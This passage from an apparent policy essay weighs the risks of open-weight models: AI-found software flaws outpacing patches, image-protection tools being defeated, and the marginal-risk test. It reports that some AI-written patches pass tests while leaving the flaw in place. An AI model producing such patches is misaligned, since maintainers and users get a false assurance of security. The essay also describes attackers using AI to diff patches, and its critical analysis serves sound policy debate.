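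Patching quickly enough is the harder problem. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. In 23% of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication, so no patching schedule would have saved the first victims. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch and find the flaw it fixed, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A model doesn't have to discover anything new to do this, and several open-weight models can probably do some of the work.

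### The queue for repairs

With AI, finding software flaws takes much less effort than repairing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches.

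VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the record harshly, counting only 217 flaws that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that number in the news. Anthropic's ledger and summary have disagreed for some time. In September the ledger showed 202 fixes while the summary listed 421, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that part of the criticism is fair and part misreads the numbers. Neither record includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own software.

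Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, the queue of unpatched flaws is growing. A May copy of the summary, preserved by the security site Openwall (2026), shows 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share had doubled to 12%, but reported flaws without a known patch had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers released around 100 patches a month between those dates. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if nobody reported another flaw.

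Some vulnerability reports don't warrant a patch. Anthropic's models rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. In open-source projects, the people who have to read the bad reports are often volunteers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human capacity to check findings is the bottleneck.

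AI can write patches too, but less reliably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without damaging the program, and some passed the tests but left the cause in place. The six flaws were unusually hard, and stronger models have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence about routine repairs, which make up most of the backlog.

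Patching can therefore replace much of the enforcement for organisations with staff to do it, but many organisations have no such staff. A third of the exploited flaws in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many small websites, and the owner of a small shop's site may not know that it needs updating. Governments could pay for repairs to widely used open-source software, which would protect those owners, who would only need to accept automatic updates.

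### A photograph has no patch

People have almost no way to stop others from making sexual images of them. In 2023, researchers at MIT released PhotoGuard, which makes invisible changes to a photograph that interfere with editing by image generators. The following year, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested similar tools that artists use to stop models from copying their style, and defeated them with simple methods such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software. PhotoGuard also can't protect photographs that are already online or new ones taken by other people, such as classmates. Expecting teenagers to stay out of photographs altogether would punish the victims.

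Matching services can slow the spread of an intimate image after the harm has occurred. StopNCII, for example, lets an adult create a digital fingerprint of the image on their own device, which participating platforms use to block copies. But the person needs a copy of the image first. Society therefore depends on enforcement most when the offender is an image maker, through the criminal law, the platforms and the companies that sell the images.

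### The marginal-risk test

How much enforcement a model justifies depends on how much harm it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging this by comparing a world with the open model to the same world without it. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is with existing tools, and looks at existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk the open model adds, asks how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions made.

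The test gives different results for the three offenders. The 2024 paper found considerable added risk from open image generators, which made sexual images of real people far easier to produce than photo-editing software had. It judged the added risk from hacking low, partly because defenders could use the same models to find flaws. That was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it does not hold for GLM-5.3. Voice cloning falls somewhere between the two, since impostors defrauded grandparents by phone long before anyone could clone a voice.

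The test of how much risk a model adds to existing tools has been useful because it exposes weak arguments. A model that explains how to write a scam email adds little if any search engine will do the same. But one serious objection to relying on this test alone is that small increases add up. If each new model makes attacks 10% more effective than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, yet after ten releases attacks are 2.6 times as effective (1.1^10). OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2022, would show the total increase.

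The choice of baseline can also hide the difference that matters most for enforcement. If an open-weight model is exactly as good at hacking as a hosted one, a test of ability would show no added risk, even though only the hosted model has logs and an account that the provider can close.

The test requires evidence that a model adds harm, and local use leaves almost none. Kapoor and colleagues want people who propose restrictions to support their proposals with data. That is fair for fraud, where victims report their losses, but data on which software an intruder used may not exist, however great the harm.

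### Harm that nobody can repair

Waiting for evidence is tolerable when the harm can be reversed. Banks can refund stolen money and companies can restore their systems from backups, though neither remedy is complete. There is no comparable remedy for an attack with a biological weapon.

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It looks for the cause in mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and ends with nine testable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

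That reasoning differs from the marginal-risk test, and an example shows why both are useful. Suppose that publishing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, but in most decades no attack would happen, so nobody could measure the increase until after one did. Deterrence is also weak against a terrorist who expects to die, and a refund is meaningless.

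Sceptics can answer that one can justify almost any restriction by multiplying a huge harm by an invented probability. The figures above are invented, and Lambert is right that earlier predictions of disaster from open models failed. This objection is strongest against broad restrictions and weaker against measures that barely affect lawful users, such as leaving material on biological weapons out of a model's training data. In O'Brien and Casper's experiment, doing so did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. Few people need a chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do mostly work in laboratories that could apply for such a model.
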